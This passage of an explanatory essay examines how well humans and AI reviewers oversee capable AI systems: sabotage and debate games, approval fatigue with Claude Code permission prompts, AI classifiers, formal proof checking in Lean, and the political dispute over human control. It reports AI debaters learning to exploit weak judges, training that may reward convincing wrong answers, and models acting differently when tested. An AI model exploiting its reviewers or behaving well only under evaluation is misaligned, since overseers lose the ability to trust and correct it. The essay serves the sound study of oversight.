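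All the players were AI models and the games were simple, so these percentages don't predict how well human reviewers would do. The differences between games are more useful. In backdoor code, greater general ability helped the saboteur more than the overseer. In debate, it helped the judge but gave the debaters little advantage. Recchia and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation for the debate result. The questions stayed equally hard, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at judging arguments.

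Developers seem to have made little use of these methods so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Approving what AI agents do

Many programmers already supervise AI agents that work faster than the programmers can read. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

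A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6%. Even the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had a higher catch rate. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not decline. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the gap is very large.

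Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". The low-prevalence effect probably contributes too, because most requests are harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who checks less carefully as requests accumulate. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than sending only some. Because the model assumes this fatigue, it isn't evidence that real people behave this way, but the drop from 17% to 5% suggests they do.

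Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have stronger preferences about how to do a job than about each command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from a gate to a switch, so they have to notice problems without being asked to check.

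### Where the comparison with clinicians breaks down

Training a language model on human approval could come close to training it to make its mistakes look convincing to the people checking it, which nobody did with the mammography AI that radiologists use. If a rater can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the right one. On questions where a persuasive answer is easier to produce than a correct one, training may favor persuasion. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

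The single advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiment show the effect on a small scale, although the researchers selected among finished arguments rather than training the models. Carro and colleagues cite a study that trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. So a reviewer as skilled as a radiologist might catch a smaller share of errors from a model trained this way than radiologists catch from medical AI.

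AI developers also have advantages that clinicians lack. A doctor may have three minutes with a patient, but a developer can ask a model the same question 20 times, in different words and in separate conversations, and investigate any disagreement. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found this useful on a small scale. Repeated questioning reveals errors the model makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time.

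Developers can also use other AI systems as reviewers, as Anthropic does with its classifier. AI reviewers don't get tired, but they may share the blind spots of the model they check. Carro and colleagues had small panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often. A developer who wants independent reviewers should not simply run more copies of the same model.

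Finally, developers can test their reviewers, human or AI, on outputs with known errors, as airports test screeners. They can do this thousands of times without endangering a patient. But people can plant only errors they understand, and reviewers who catch those may still miss errors that nobody recognizes. When developers test the models themselves, good behavior may not carry over to real use, because models increasingly distinguish the two, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

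### Checks that do not depend on a person's impression

The most reliable way to review work beyond one's own ability is to check it with something other than human judgment. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an example from mathematics, the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs that month, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

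The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. People no longer have to follow the whole argument to know that it is valid. The method also finds mistakes that human reviewers missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

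People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. Lean would accept a proof of that statement for a useless program that always returns an empty list. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to understand the subject, and if they miss an error in the statement, the proof may not establish what they wanted.

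Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can confirm that a diagnosis is right, that a job applicant was the best choice or that a business plan is wise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that supervising an AI's intermediate steps works best in mathematics because each step has an answer that can be verified. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no such answers.

In many fields, people can still check part of an AI's work, such as by testing a program or looking up a cited court case. But these checks don't cover everything, and the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers may have confirmed parts of a wrong answer and come to trust the rest.

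### The dispute over keeping people in control

In November 2026, governments and AI companies were arguing over how much people should delegate to AI more capable than themselves. That month, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that covers human oversight and independent checks.

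A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

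Experiments on reviewers are evidence about whether a legal right to the final say gives people control in practice. If officials approve nearly everything an AI recommends and seldom notice when it is wrong, they have delegated the decision, whatever the law says. The experiments can't settle how much power people ought to keep. Someone could accept that an AI makes better decisions and still want elected governments to decide, because people disagree about what counts as better and need a way to change course.
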